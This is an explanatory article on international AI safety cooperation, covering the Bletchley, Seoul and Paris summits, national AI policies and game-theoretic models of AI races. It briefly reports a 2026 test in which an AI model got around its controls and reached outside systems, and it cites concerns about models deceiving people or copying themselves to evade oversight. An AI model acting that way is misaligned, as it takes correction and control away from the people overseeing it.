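# AI safety cooperation between countries with different priorities

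## What countries have tried to agree on, and what it means for an agreement to last

International cooperation on AI safety is joint work by governments to limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Most of it dates from November 2023, when the United Kingdom, 27 other countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park, England, for the first summit on the subject. Governments have since met in Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026), and the meetings are known together as the AI summit series. Alongside the summits, government testing bodies have begun to compare methods, and the Council of Europe has drawn up a treaty. The participants have never fully agreed on the purpose of this cooperation. Some governments put preventing serious harm first, while others put growth and technological lead first and treat new safety rules as a burden that must be justified.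 This disagreement has considerably affected which agreements lasted.

### Frontier AI and why its risks cross borders

The systems at issue are general-purpose AI models, software that learns patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many different jobs, from writing code to summarising research. "Frontier AI" means the most capable of these at a given time, so the models it covers change from year to year. For this reason, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report from a Beijing-based international organisation, does not define the term by a fixed size or amount of computing power. It also extends the term to agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention) and robots built on frontier models. An agreement that names particular systems will therefore soon be out of date, but leaving them unnamed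 gives the parties room to dispute whom it covers.

Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for governments. Most countries will therefore use frontier models that others built, so they have reason to want international rules but little leverage over what those rules contain.

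Malicious use covers fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The attacker, the model's developer and the victim can easily be in three different countries. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, make this worse because nobody can recall them after release and users can remove their safeguards more easily. A permissive release policy in one country therefore puts people in other countries at risk too.

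Malfunctions range from invented facts and faulty code to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026 the experts judged that existing systems were not capable of this. The World Internet Conference points to later evidence from the summer of 2026, when models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic affected real outside systems. OpenAI's model got around its controls, while a misconfigured test set-up at Anthropic let the models reach them. Neither case was a loss of control in the experts' sense, because people could still intervene. But a mistake in one company's test environment reached other people's computers, which could be in any country.

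The third group, systemic risks, comes from the spread of AI through society, such as job losses or people no longer checking AI output. The case for international action is weakest for this group, because a government can respond to job losses with its own training and tax policy. It is stronger where countries share suppliers. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, found in 2025 that generative AI depends on a small number of chip, cloud and model suppliers, so a failure at one of them could hit many banks at once.

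A shared danger gives governments a motive to cooperate, but many have not acted on it. When the World Internet Conference's researchers assessed 24 countries using public evidence, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Cross-border notification and joint exercises also lagged.

### What each form of agreement obliges a state to do

Most agreements between governments on AI are declarations. Canada's justice department defines a declaration as a generally non-binding written instrument that sets out international principles and may have political or moral force. According to the United Nations thesaurus entry *Declarations*, it expresses "a commitment of will" without the binding force of a legal norm. A government that ignores a declaration breaks no law and risks at most its reputation. Strictly speaking, states do not sign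 such texts, although officials and reporters often call the states "signatories". The Bletchley Declaration, for example, ends with a list of "the countries represented".

A technical network commits states to less on paper but can be more durable in practice. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU adopted a Statement of Intent on AI safety science (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024). They expressed a "shared intent to take steps" towards common scientific understanding, which "may include" sharing information about models, exchanging tests and datasets, and monitoring incidents. No state is required to do any of this. However, the work falls to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Their staff have budgets and can continue working between summits, even when leaders are in dispute.

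Governments also collect promises from companies, pass domestic laws that affect other countries, form smaller coalitions and make bilateral deals. Only a treaty binds states under international law, and treaties are slow to take effect. The Council of Europe (2026), a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, describes its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence as the first legally binding international treaty in the field, and counted 21 signatories by 15 June 2026.

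A state that signs the convention must still ratify it, usually through its parliament, before it is bound. The convention takes effect roughly three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. The EU signed in September 2024 and ratified in May 2026. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, but in mid-2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still showed no ratification for either. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments have so far mostly used declarations to address the dangers that brought them to Bletchley Park, such as weapons and loss of control.

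### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Researchers had worked on AI safety for more than a decade before heads of government took it up. Until then, policy circles had talked mainly about "AI ethics", according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a national AI Safety Institute in the last week of October 2023 and days later opened an AI safety summit limited to about 100 people. Governments produced four main texts at that summit and the next one, in Seoul.

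| Text | Who joined | Main undertaking |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, with both the US and China | Identify frontier risks together and build national policies to match |
| Safety testing statement, 2 November 2023 | Ten countries, the EU and ten AI companies, without China | Governments and developers to work together on testing |
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May 2024, with the Statement of Intent attached | The same ten countries and the EU | Treat safety, innovation and inclusivity as linked goals, and link the safety institutes |
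| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Work on risk thresholds before the Paris summit |

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern, and disinformation as a risk that these models might amplify. They agreed that many of these risks are "inherently international in nature". They also wrote that developers of unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility to make them safe, including by testing them.

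The countries agreed to a modest agenda. They would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop risk-based policies in each country, "collaborating as appropriate" and accepting that approaches may differ. The declaration also says countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. Innovation was therefore part of the agreement from the start, and a government could endorse the declaration without deciding whether safety or innovation should take priority when they conflict. That probably helps explain why both the United States and China endorsed it.

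Far fewer countries joined the agreement on safety testing. Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US adopted *Safety Testing* (2023) on the second day, together with the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China did not join, although it had joined the broader agreement on principles within the previous 24 hours.

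In *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), the UK government announced that South Korea would co-host a small virtual summit within six months and that France would host the next full summit in a year. The French summit took place in February 2025, fifteen months after the announcement.

### Seoul, May 2024

The Seoul meeting widened the agenda. In the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". The Asia Business Daily reported that South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, valued the declaration because leaders had adopted it, whereas the Bletchley agreement was among ministers. Ten countries joined the Seoul declaration, compared with 28 at Bletchley. Some critics thought the extra topics diluted what had made the first summit distinctive. CSIS saw some merit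 in this complaint but pointed to the growing number of safety institutes as a solid result.

The next day, ministers went further on substance in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which describes two kinds of AI capability that could pose severe risks. One is the ability to meaningfully help non-state actors who seek chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

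The ministers then turned to risk thresholds. A risk threshold is a level of capability or danger at which a developer or government has agreed to act. Under a simple threshold, a developer might hold back a model if a test showed that it gave a beginner real help towards making a biological weapon. The ministers' version was more complicated because they wanted to know when risks would be severe "without appropriate mitigations". That depends on safeguards, foreseeable misuse and where people deploy the model, as well as on what the model can do. Two governments could therefore look at the same test score and disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

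Ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. A government could keep to that wording without ever adopting a threshold. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, went further and presented the statement as countries agreeing for the first time to develop shared thresholds. Even the ministers' weaker wording was the most checkable promise governments had made, because it included a product (proposals) and a deadline less than nine months away. Sixteen companies made parallel promises at the same summit.

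China was absent from the Seoul leaders' declaration because the organisers had invited it only to the ministers' day, as they had at Bletchley. Chinese officials attended that day in person, yet the regulatory news service MLex reported, in *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), that China was not part of the agreements. Neither the British hosts nor MLex gave a reason. Brazil and Ireland were also on the Bletchley list but missing from the Seoul ministerial statement, while Mexico and New Zealand were new. The broad coalition of 2023 had lost one of its two most important members before the Paris summit, at a meeting where safety was still first on the agenda, so the later quarrel over safety and innovation cannot fully explain which countries leave.

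### Four measures of durability

An agreement can last in one respect and fail in another, so durability needs more than one measure. The texts of 2023 and 2024 are the starting point for each measure. They record what governments would accept then, and much has changed since.

The first measure of whether an agreement lasts is which countries stay in it. The United States agreed to the Bletchley and Seoul texts but declined to sign the Paris one, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

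The second is content, meaning what the text still calls for. According to CSIS, the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents in Paris.

The next question is implementation, or whether governments and the people they appoint do what they promised. The summit governments commissioned a shared scientific assessment of AI risk, and the experts delivered an interim version in time for the Seoul summit and a second full edition in February 2026.

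The last measure is whether an agreement survives a change of government or host. Britain's AI Safety Institute outlived the Sunak government that founded it, though it was renamed the AI Security Institute. Such political changes are frequent. Sunak and Yoon chaired the leaders' session in Seoul together, and both were out of office by April 2025. The summit series also had no secretariat or membership rules to carry it from one host to the next. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) thought this informality had helped governments to commit early on. They also warned that it left progress dependent on political will and on hosts who might know less about advanced AI than the first ones did.

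Membership is the easiest of the four to count and to misread. By CSIS's figures, 29 countries and blocs endorsed the Bletchley text and 61, about twice as many, signed in Paris. But the Paris signatories did not include the United States, and an agreement on frontier AI covers much less without the government that has authority over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

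## What governments mean by putting safety or innovation first

The Bletchley text did not specify whether safety or speed should take priority when the two conflict. A safety-first government would choose safety, while an innovation-first government would choose growth, adoption or technological lead. Almost every national strategy promises both safety and innovation, so the promises alone reveal little about which a government would choose. Better evidence comes from which dangers it has in mind, what it fears losing, and what it did when it had to choose.

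### The United States

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes the order's policies for the government's own use of AI and its instructions to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to write guidelines. The order also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. In the order, "safety" covered discrimination, privacy and jobs as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

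A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order without a vote in Congress. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of the new term, and three days later signed the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The new order required officials to review actions taken under Biden's and suspend, revise or rescind those that conflicted with the new policy, which left room for some safety work to continue. The OECD (2026), in its database of national AI policies, overstates this by describing the new order as revoking all of those actions.

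The White House gave a fuller statement in *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), much of which is about deregulation. The plan called for agencies to look for rules that hinder AI and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding funding. It also called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk, so several of Biden's concerns no longer counted as safety issues.

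The plan still covered other dangers. It described the inner workings of frontier systems as "poorly understood" and proposed a research programme on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output) and on control. It called for government testers to evaluate whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It would also require any institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, with enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". ARI, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, counted six areas in which the plan would increase oversight and reduce risk.

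In December 2025 Trump still described Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Six months later, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order signed on 2 June, moved some way back towards oversight. It requires agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The order expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence or pre-approval.

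Trump had called off an earlier signing in May because he was concerned that the order "could have been a blocker" to the American lead over China (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026). Accounts differ on how much the order changed before he signed it. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft included a request for 90 days of access, and that the White House retreated after the industry complained. But Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed text nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May. The 90-day request may have come from a still older draft, in which case the companies had won most of what they wanted before Trump called off the signing.

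Observers also disagreed about what the order meant. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, described it as a change of course, while Axios' headline, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), presented it as an evasion. Wang (2026), a commentator in China's defence press, called it a compromise between "innovation first" and national security in *美发布新版人工智能行政令*, which seems the most accurate of the three descriptions. Wang noted that the focus had narrowed from AI safety in general to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Wang also cited polls in which about 70% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, so the White House had to consider the public as well as companies.

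On 29 September the White House responded to the summer's testing incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with a voluntary accord between Trump and six companies: those three plus Google, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to internal controls, independent audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord morally binding and said firms should police themselves, though the text allows that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

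Seven weeks later, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meeting in Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. News outlets differed on what he said next. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation, while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) gives the word as "robust". Only the "globalist" version leaves room for strict American rules. It also fits better with an accord that had just allowed for domestic law, although Trump also rejected "anything to control and stifle" the technology, which could cover almost any rule.

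### Britain and the European Union

Growth was part of British AI policy from the beginning, although Britain is often described as having moved from safety to growth. In March 2023, seven months before the Bletchley summit, the Sunak government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which proposed no new AI law and left AI to existing regulators. The summit added a specific concern about frontier models to that policy.

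The Labour government that took office in July 2024 made growth its central mission. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped Sunak prepare the Bletchley summit, wrote its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. He recommended more computing power, faster planning approval for data centres, wider use of AI in public services and continued support for the AI Safety Institute. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *Paris AI summit signals pivot from safety to adoption*, links the plan to a wish to change the perception that developing AI in Britain is harder than it should be. It adds that ministers also wanted good trade terms from Trump, and that some in the technology industry would welcome visible distance from EU rules.

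The same government had pledged statutory guardrails for the most powerful systems and introduced a code of practice on AI cybersecurity. In February 2025, a spokesperson summed up its position as "ensuring the balance between opportunity and security". Safety in this sense mostly means national security, and the government fears that pursuing it will reduce investment.

The EU began with legislation. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts systems by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights, and adds duties for providers of general-purpose models. European safety policy therefore covers biased hiring tools as well as models that could help someone make a weapon. Consumer and civil-rights groups had pushed for this broad scope.

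Pressure in the other direction came largely from European industry. In a September 2024 report on competitiveness, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, cited the act's requirements for general-purpose models as part of a precautionary approach that "hinders innovation". By the following February, according to Pinsent Masons, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had announced a €200 billion investment initiative and promised to "cut red tape", and the Commission had added "simplification" of its digital rules to its work programme. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the act's duties for high-risk systems. The EU kept the law throughout but argued about how much of it to apply and when.

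### China

China's rulers want both rapid development and close political control, and do not present these goals as conflicting. The State Council's 2017 plan for AI aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 give equal weight to development and security, and they require services offered to the public to reflect "core socialist values" and avoid content that threatens state power. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese official who speaks of AI safety may be referring to a model's technical reliability or to whether its output is politically acceptable.

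Some Chinese concerns are very close to those in the Bletchley Declaration. In September 2024 China's national cybersecurity standards committee published a safety framework. Its list of risks includes AI helping with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and people losing control of AI in the future.

Beijing's international proposals combine these worries with a demand for access to technology. In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the government called for AI to remain under human control. It also objected to exclusive groups and technological monopolies that hold back other countries, an evident reference to American export controls on advanced chips. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 covered infrastructure and help for developing countries as well as safety. President Xi Jinping repeated the call for human control in Shenzhen in November 2026, according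 to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

China asks for international rules and the United States refuses them, but this does not by itself show that China puts safety first. China's proposals would burden it less than the United States, because they include the restrictions on its chip supply among the problems to be solved. The proposals are good evidence of what Beijing wants from other states, but its domestic rules, which give priority to political content, are better evidence of what it will accept for its own companies.

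### India and other developing countries

Governments of countries that build few frontier models can see missing out on AI as the more immediate danger. The Indian government's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 include the principle "innovation over restraint", under which responsible innovation should come before caution, other things being equal. The guidelines also include a principle on safety and resilience, and they favour existing law and voluntary measures over a new AI statute.

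According to *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, India wants to run AI on its existing public digital systems and across its 22 languages, rather than build every layer of the technology itself. A system that fails in Hindi or Tamil is a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because it could give a farmer or patient a wrong answer. The domestic push comes from the digital ministry, start-ups and a very large number of young engineers.

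According to Brookings, governments elsewhere in the developing world also fear that economic and regulatory barriers will shut them out or that the available systems will not suit them. The African Union's continental AI strategy of July 2024 similarly treats AI mainly as a means of development. When such a government objects to a safety rule, it may still agree with the rule's aim. If a testing requirement raises the price of a model or delays it by a year, it hurts people in countries that had little say in the requirement.

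### Canada, Norway and Finland

Canada has moved a long way from regulation toward economic benefit without a clear break. In November 2024 the government launched a national AI safety institute. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have regulated high-impact systems, lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Faveri and colleagues record that the government appointed a task force in 2025 to renew the country's AI strategy, and there were signs of a new bill on trust and privacy. Evan Solomon, the first minister for AI, said that year that Canada would put less weight on warnings and regulation and more on economic benefit. Canada has long been strong in AI research, and its governments worry that other countries will profit from it instead.

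Norway and Finland were not among the 28 countries at Bletchley, and their strategies are mostly about using AI well. Finland's 2017 report, *Finland's Age of Artificial Intelligence*, aimed to make the country a leader in applying AI. Norway's digital strategy of September 2024 set a target of 80% of public bodies using AI in 2025 and all of them by 2030. It also called for a national AI infrastructure, with models that work in Norwegian and Sámi. In these strategies, safety largely means that citizens can trust public services that use AI. Finland applies the EU's rules as a member state and Norway is adopting them through the European Economic Area, so neither has to decide alone how strict to be.

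| Government | What "safety" mainly covers | Cost it fears | Who pushes at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, since 2025 | Cyberattacks, weapons, foreign models | Losing the lead to China | AI companies, security agencies |
| United Kingdom | National security, frontier models | Lost investment and growth | Growth ministers, technology firms |
| European Union | Health, safety, fundamental rights, large-scale risks | Falling behind in investment | Rights groups one way, industry the other |
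| China | Political stability, weapons, loss of control | Exclusion from chips and markets | Party and regulators, industrial planners |
| India | Reliability for local users, resilience | Exclusion from the technology | Digital ministry, start-ups, engineers |
| Canada | Advanced-model risks, privacy | Others profiting from its research | Researchers, the AI minister |
| Norway and Finland | Trust in public services, rights | Slow adoption, reliance on foreign models | Public bodies, businesses |

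### Where the two labels mislead

Describing a country as putting safety or innovation first soon becomes inaccurate, because governments change their priorities while in office as well as at elections. The Trump administration spent 2025 removing barriers to AI and then, in June 2026, asked companies for early access to their models. The European Commission first proposed loosening the EU's AI law little more than a year after it took effect, with Ursula von der Leyen as president throughout.

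A government that generally puts innovation first can also put safety first on particular issues. In January 2025, Trump ordered the White House budget office to revise Biden's guidance on federal use of AI within 60 days. The office issued the revised guidance that April and, as Brookings points out, still told agencies to keep "strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy". The Action Plan left developers free to decide whether to publish a model's weights, but would have made DNA screening compulsory. On engineered pathogens, the White House evidently thought the harm serious enough, and the burden of screening light enough, to put safety first.

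The labels also conflate whether a government wants safety work with whether it will accept international rules about it. In New Delhi in February 2026, the United States rejected global governance of AI but endorsed a voluntary declaration. It also objects to common rules selectively, rejecting those that might bind its own developers while being willing to ask other states for strict ones that protect its lead. In the Action Plan, the White House complained that the United Nations, the G7 and other bodies had too often advocated burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct. In the same document, it urged allies to adopt American export controls on chips and proposed secondary tariffs, which penalize third countries, to make them comply.

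Two governments can also agree that safety matters but mean different things by it. British officials might worry about a model that helps a terrorist, and Chinese officials about one that criticises the Party, and both would say they were working on AI safety. They could cooperate on preventing models from helping terrorists, but an agreement to make AI "safe" in general would let each government carry on as before.

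The distinction is still useful when a government has to give something up. Trump's delay of the June order is a fairly clear example. The proposal was about security, but Trump thought it might slow American companies, and the final version was voluntary. The United States was therefore putting innovation first on model testing at that time. Describing a government's priority on one issue at one time is more accurate than classifying whole countries as safety-first or innovation-first.

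### The case for putting safety first

A company that releases a dangerous model collects the revenue, while much of the damage falls on other people. Customers cannot correct this by choosing a different product, because the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have been one. Competition makes the problem worse, because a developer that spends an extra three months on testing may lose the market to one that does not, even if both would have preferred to wait. A rule that applies to every developer removes that disadvantage, and if developers are in several countries, it has to apply in all of them.

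Where harm is permanent and knowledge is poor, it also makes sense to act before the evidence is complete. A government can repeal a rule that turns out to be too strict, with some lost growth, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded or a pathogen that somebody has released. The White House drew a different conclusion, but its own description of frontier models as poorly understood supports this part of the case.

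Many governments prefer to argue that safety helps adoption, because people and firms will not use what they do not trust. In the Action Plan, the White House cited distrust and a lack of clear governance and risk standards as reasons why sectors such as healthcare are slow to adopt AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "Safety is how trust is earned" at the signing of the September accord (quoted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

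The adoption argument holds for a hospital deciding whether to buy a diagnostic tool, because the hospital can see errors and a recognised test would help it choose. The argument is much weaker for rare and extreme dangers. A model that could help someone build a weapon may still be reliable for ordinary customers, so safeguards against that misuse will add few sales. The argument therefore supports safety measures that companies already have some reason to take, but a government has to be willing to pay for the others.

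### The case for putting innovation first

Delay also harms people, though they are harder to identify. If an AI model speeds up the search for a drug, a rule that delays the model also delays the drug. In a country with too few doctors or teachers, an imperfect system may be much better than nothing.

Early rules can also protect dominant companies, as US vice-president JD Vance argued in Paris. Compliance often has a fixed cost, which is harder for small companies to bear. If a testing regime cost $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05% of it on testing, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend half. Large firms can also afford to help write the rules. This is a serious objection to a law that covers every AI product. It is a weaker objection to rules that cover only frontier models, because a company that can spend hundreds of millions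 of dollars building one can usually pay to have it tested. Smaller firms that adapt other companies' models would still need protection from duties meant for the original developer.

Governments also put innovation first to keep or gain a lead over rivals. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan argued that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. A country that slows down alone may hand that role to a rival with weaker safeguards, in which case the world would face the danger anyway. Staying ahead also has a safety argument, because it gives the leader some warning. The Action Plan expected the risks in American frontier models to be a preview of what adversaries would have later.

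How far a safety rule sets back the leader depends on what it delays. With a 30-day wait before release, users get the model a month later, but researchers can keep working on the next one in the meantime, so the lead shrinks by a month at most and does not shrink further with each release. A rule that slows training or research would set the leader back more, since the lost time could build up from one model to the next. Advocates of the innovation-first approach often speak as if all safety rules slowed training or research. The June 2026 scheme was voluntary and affected only the timing of release, but Trump still worried that an earlier version of it might be a blocker.

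Regulators may also regulate the wrong things when a technology is new. When the European Commission moved to simplify its rules, some European companies had already done compliance work that Pinsent Masons thought might prove unnecessary. Waiting to regulate would have avoided that waste. Whether waiting is wise in general depends on whether a country can recover from the first serious failure. The incidents of summer 2026 were recoverable, and Washington had time to respond with an accord. Regulating after the event is safe enough for a government that expects later failures to be similar, but not for one that expects an engineered epidemic.

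## Why different priorities make agreements hard to keep

Two governments can agree that frontier AI is dangerous and still disagree about how much to give up to make it safer. Each weighs what it would give up for a safeguard against how much it values the safeguard, so the same agreement may benefit one government and leave the other worse off. This difference can break an agreement, but it doesn't always.

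### Three states and one safeguard

Suppose three states must each decide whether to adopt a safeguard, such as compulsory testing before a model's release. Each state that adopts it cuts the risk to all three by 2 percentage points. State A values the harm at 300 (the units do not matter), State B at 150 and State C at 50. In the same units, the safeguard would cost 4 for State A and 5 each for States B and C.

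| State | Worth to it of each safeguard | Cost of its own | Result if it adopts alone | Result if all three adopt | Result if only the other two adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 2 | 14 | 12 |
| B | 3 | 5 | −2 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 5 | −4 | −2 | 2 |

A's own safeguard is worth 6 to A (2% of 300) and costs 4, so A adopts it whatever the others do. B gains 4 if all three act (9 − 5) but 6 if it drops out while the others carry on, so it needs a penalty or payment above 2 to stay in. C loses 2 even if everyone complies (3 − 5 = −2), so it has good reason to refuse.

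A safety-first government is in A's position. An innovation-first government may resemble B because it counts lost growth or a lost lead as part of the cost, or C because it thinks the harm is small. Negotiators have to treat B and C differently, since monitoring and a modest penalty might hold B to its promise, but C would need compensation or different terms.

The three states together would still be better off if C joined, because C's safeguard is worth 10 to the group and costs 5. A could arrange this by paying B 2.5 and C 4.5 for adopting safeguards. A would then end up with 7 instead of the 2 it gets by acting alone, and B and C would also come out ahead. Threats would work less well. A cannot credibly threaten to drop its own safeguard if B leaves, because B knows that dropping it would make A worse off. Other states can take advantage of a safety-first government because they can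 rely on it to protect itself.

If the safeguard costs only 0.5, all three states adopt it without prompting. Cheap technical work, such as joint testing, is therefore likely to survive quarrels between leaders. Costly limits on training or release are likely to fail unless somebody pays for them or punishes states that leave. Cheap work may still be valuable, since the safeguard in the example reduces the risk by the same 6 points at either cost.

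### Prisoner's dilemmas and assurance games

A country in a prisoner's dilemma does better by breaking an AI safety agreement whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer that everyone keep it. A country in an assurance game (also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma) wants to keep the agreement as long as it expects the others to. Both games can end with everyone cheating. Believable evidence that the others are complying is enough to prevent this in an assurance game, but a prisoner's dilemma requires penalties or payments that make cheating less worthwhile.

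The game that states are playing depends partly on how the danger works. Suppose the safeguard is a ban on releasing the weights of dangerous models, and a single country that allows release can cancel the benefit of everyone else's bans. The risk then falls by the full 6 points if all three states adopt the ban, and not at all otherwise. If the other two also comply, B gains 4 by complying and nothing by cheating, so it no longer needs a penalty to keep it in the agreement. C still loses 2 by complying, and its refusal now leaves the other two with no reduction in risk.

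Countries' beliefs about winning also affect whether they keep agreements. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can substitute for human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that finishes first receives a payoff F, and the other receives S. If only one country accelerates, the cautious one still finishes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer harm c from misuse, loss of control or war.

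Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(F − S). If this gain is greater than the shared danger, c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in an assurance game, in which mutual caution and a race are both stable. For example, if F is 100, S is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain is 16, so a shared danger of 10 produces a prisoner's dilemma and a danger of 20 produces an assurance game.

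Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same view of the danger. Suppose instead that one government puts c at 20 and the other at 10. The second accelerates whatever the first does. The first would prefer mutual caution, but it accelerates too, because its rival has already created the danger and caution would only lower its chance of winning. One government that puts innovation first is therefore enough to start a race, even if the other is sincere about safety.

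A government that sees very little danger may not want an agreement at all. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a game in which two unsafe players earn 2 each per round, while two safe players earn only 1. Game theorists call this a deadlock, because both players prefer the race. But unsafe players also risk losing everything. Over a whole game, two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss. Mutual safety is therefore the better outcome once the chance of losing everything passes about 13%. In the experiment, falling behind pushed players towards unsafe choices.

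*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all economically useful work) in which one country can start ahead of the other and racing carries an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. If two equally capable rivals have fairly good information and the winner takes everything, the paper's formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above about 8.9 times, each country would pause even if the other raced. If the winner's advantage shrinks by 30%, the first threshold falls to about 0.8. When one country is well ahead, however, the leader may want to pause while the laggard takes the opportunity to race.

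The same study argues that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, and cites Biden's 2023 executive order and the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which weakens this evidence. The public and researchers may have become more worried, but a government can still change how much weight it gives a danger in one day.

Countries that deal with each other repeatedly have a reason to keep agreements, because cheating now can lose them cooperation later. But this deterrent may disappear once a country reaches AGI. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, cooperation can survive a prisoner's dilemma if cautious development brings greater benefits in the rounds before AGI. If accelerating is worth 16 and the danger is set at 10, that advantage must exceed about 0.7 per round when there is a 90% chance that nobody reaches AGI in the round, and 6 when the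 chance is 50%. An agreement that holds while AGI seems distant could therefore break as AGI approaches, even if neither government's goals change.

### Uncertainty, secrecy and relative advantage

Unlike the three states in the example, real governments do not know exactly how much risk each safeguard removes. Uncertainty about where a disaster begins is especially harmful to cooperation. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes climate experiments in which players had to contribute enough as a group to avoid a catastrophe. When the threshold was uncertain, contributions collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. The risk thresholds that ministers promised at Seoul would have helped with this problem, but that promise also needed the most agreement about evidence.

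Secrecy makes cheating more profitable. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms whose risk of disaster rises as their AI gets further ahead of safety research. The only stable outcome is racing when the danger is low and restraint when it is high enough. In between, the firms may race or hold back together. If a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The model is about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think it may also apply to the United States and China.

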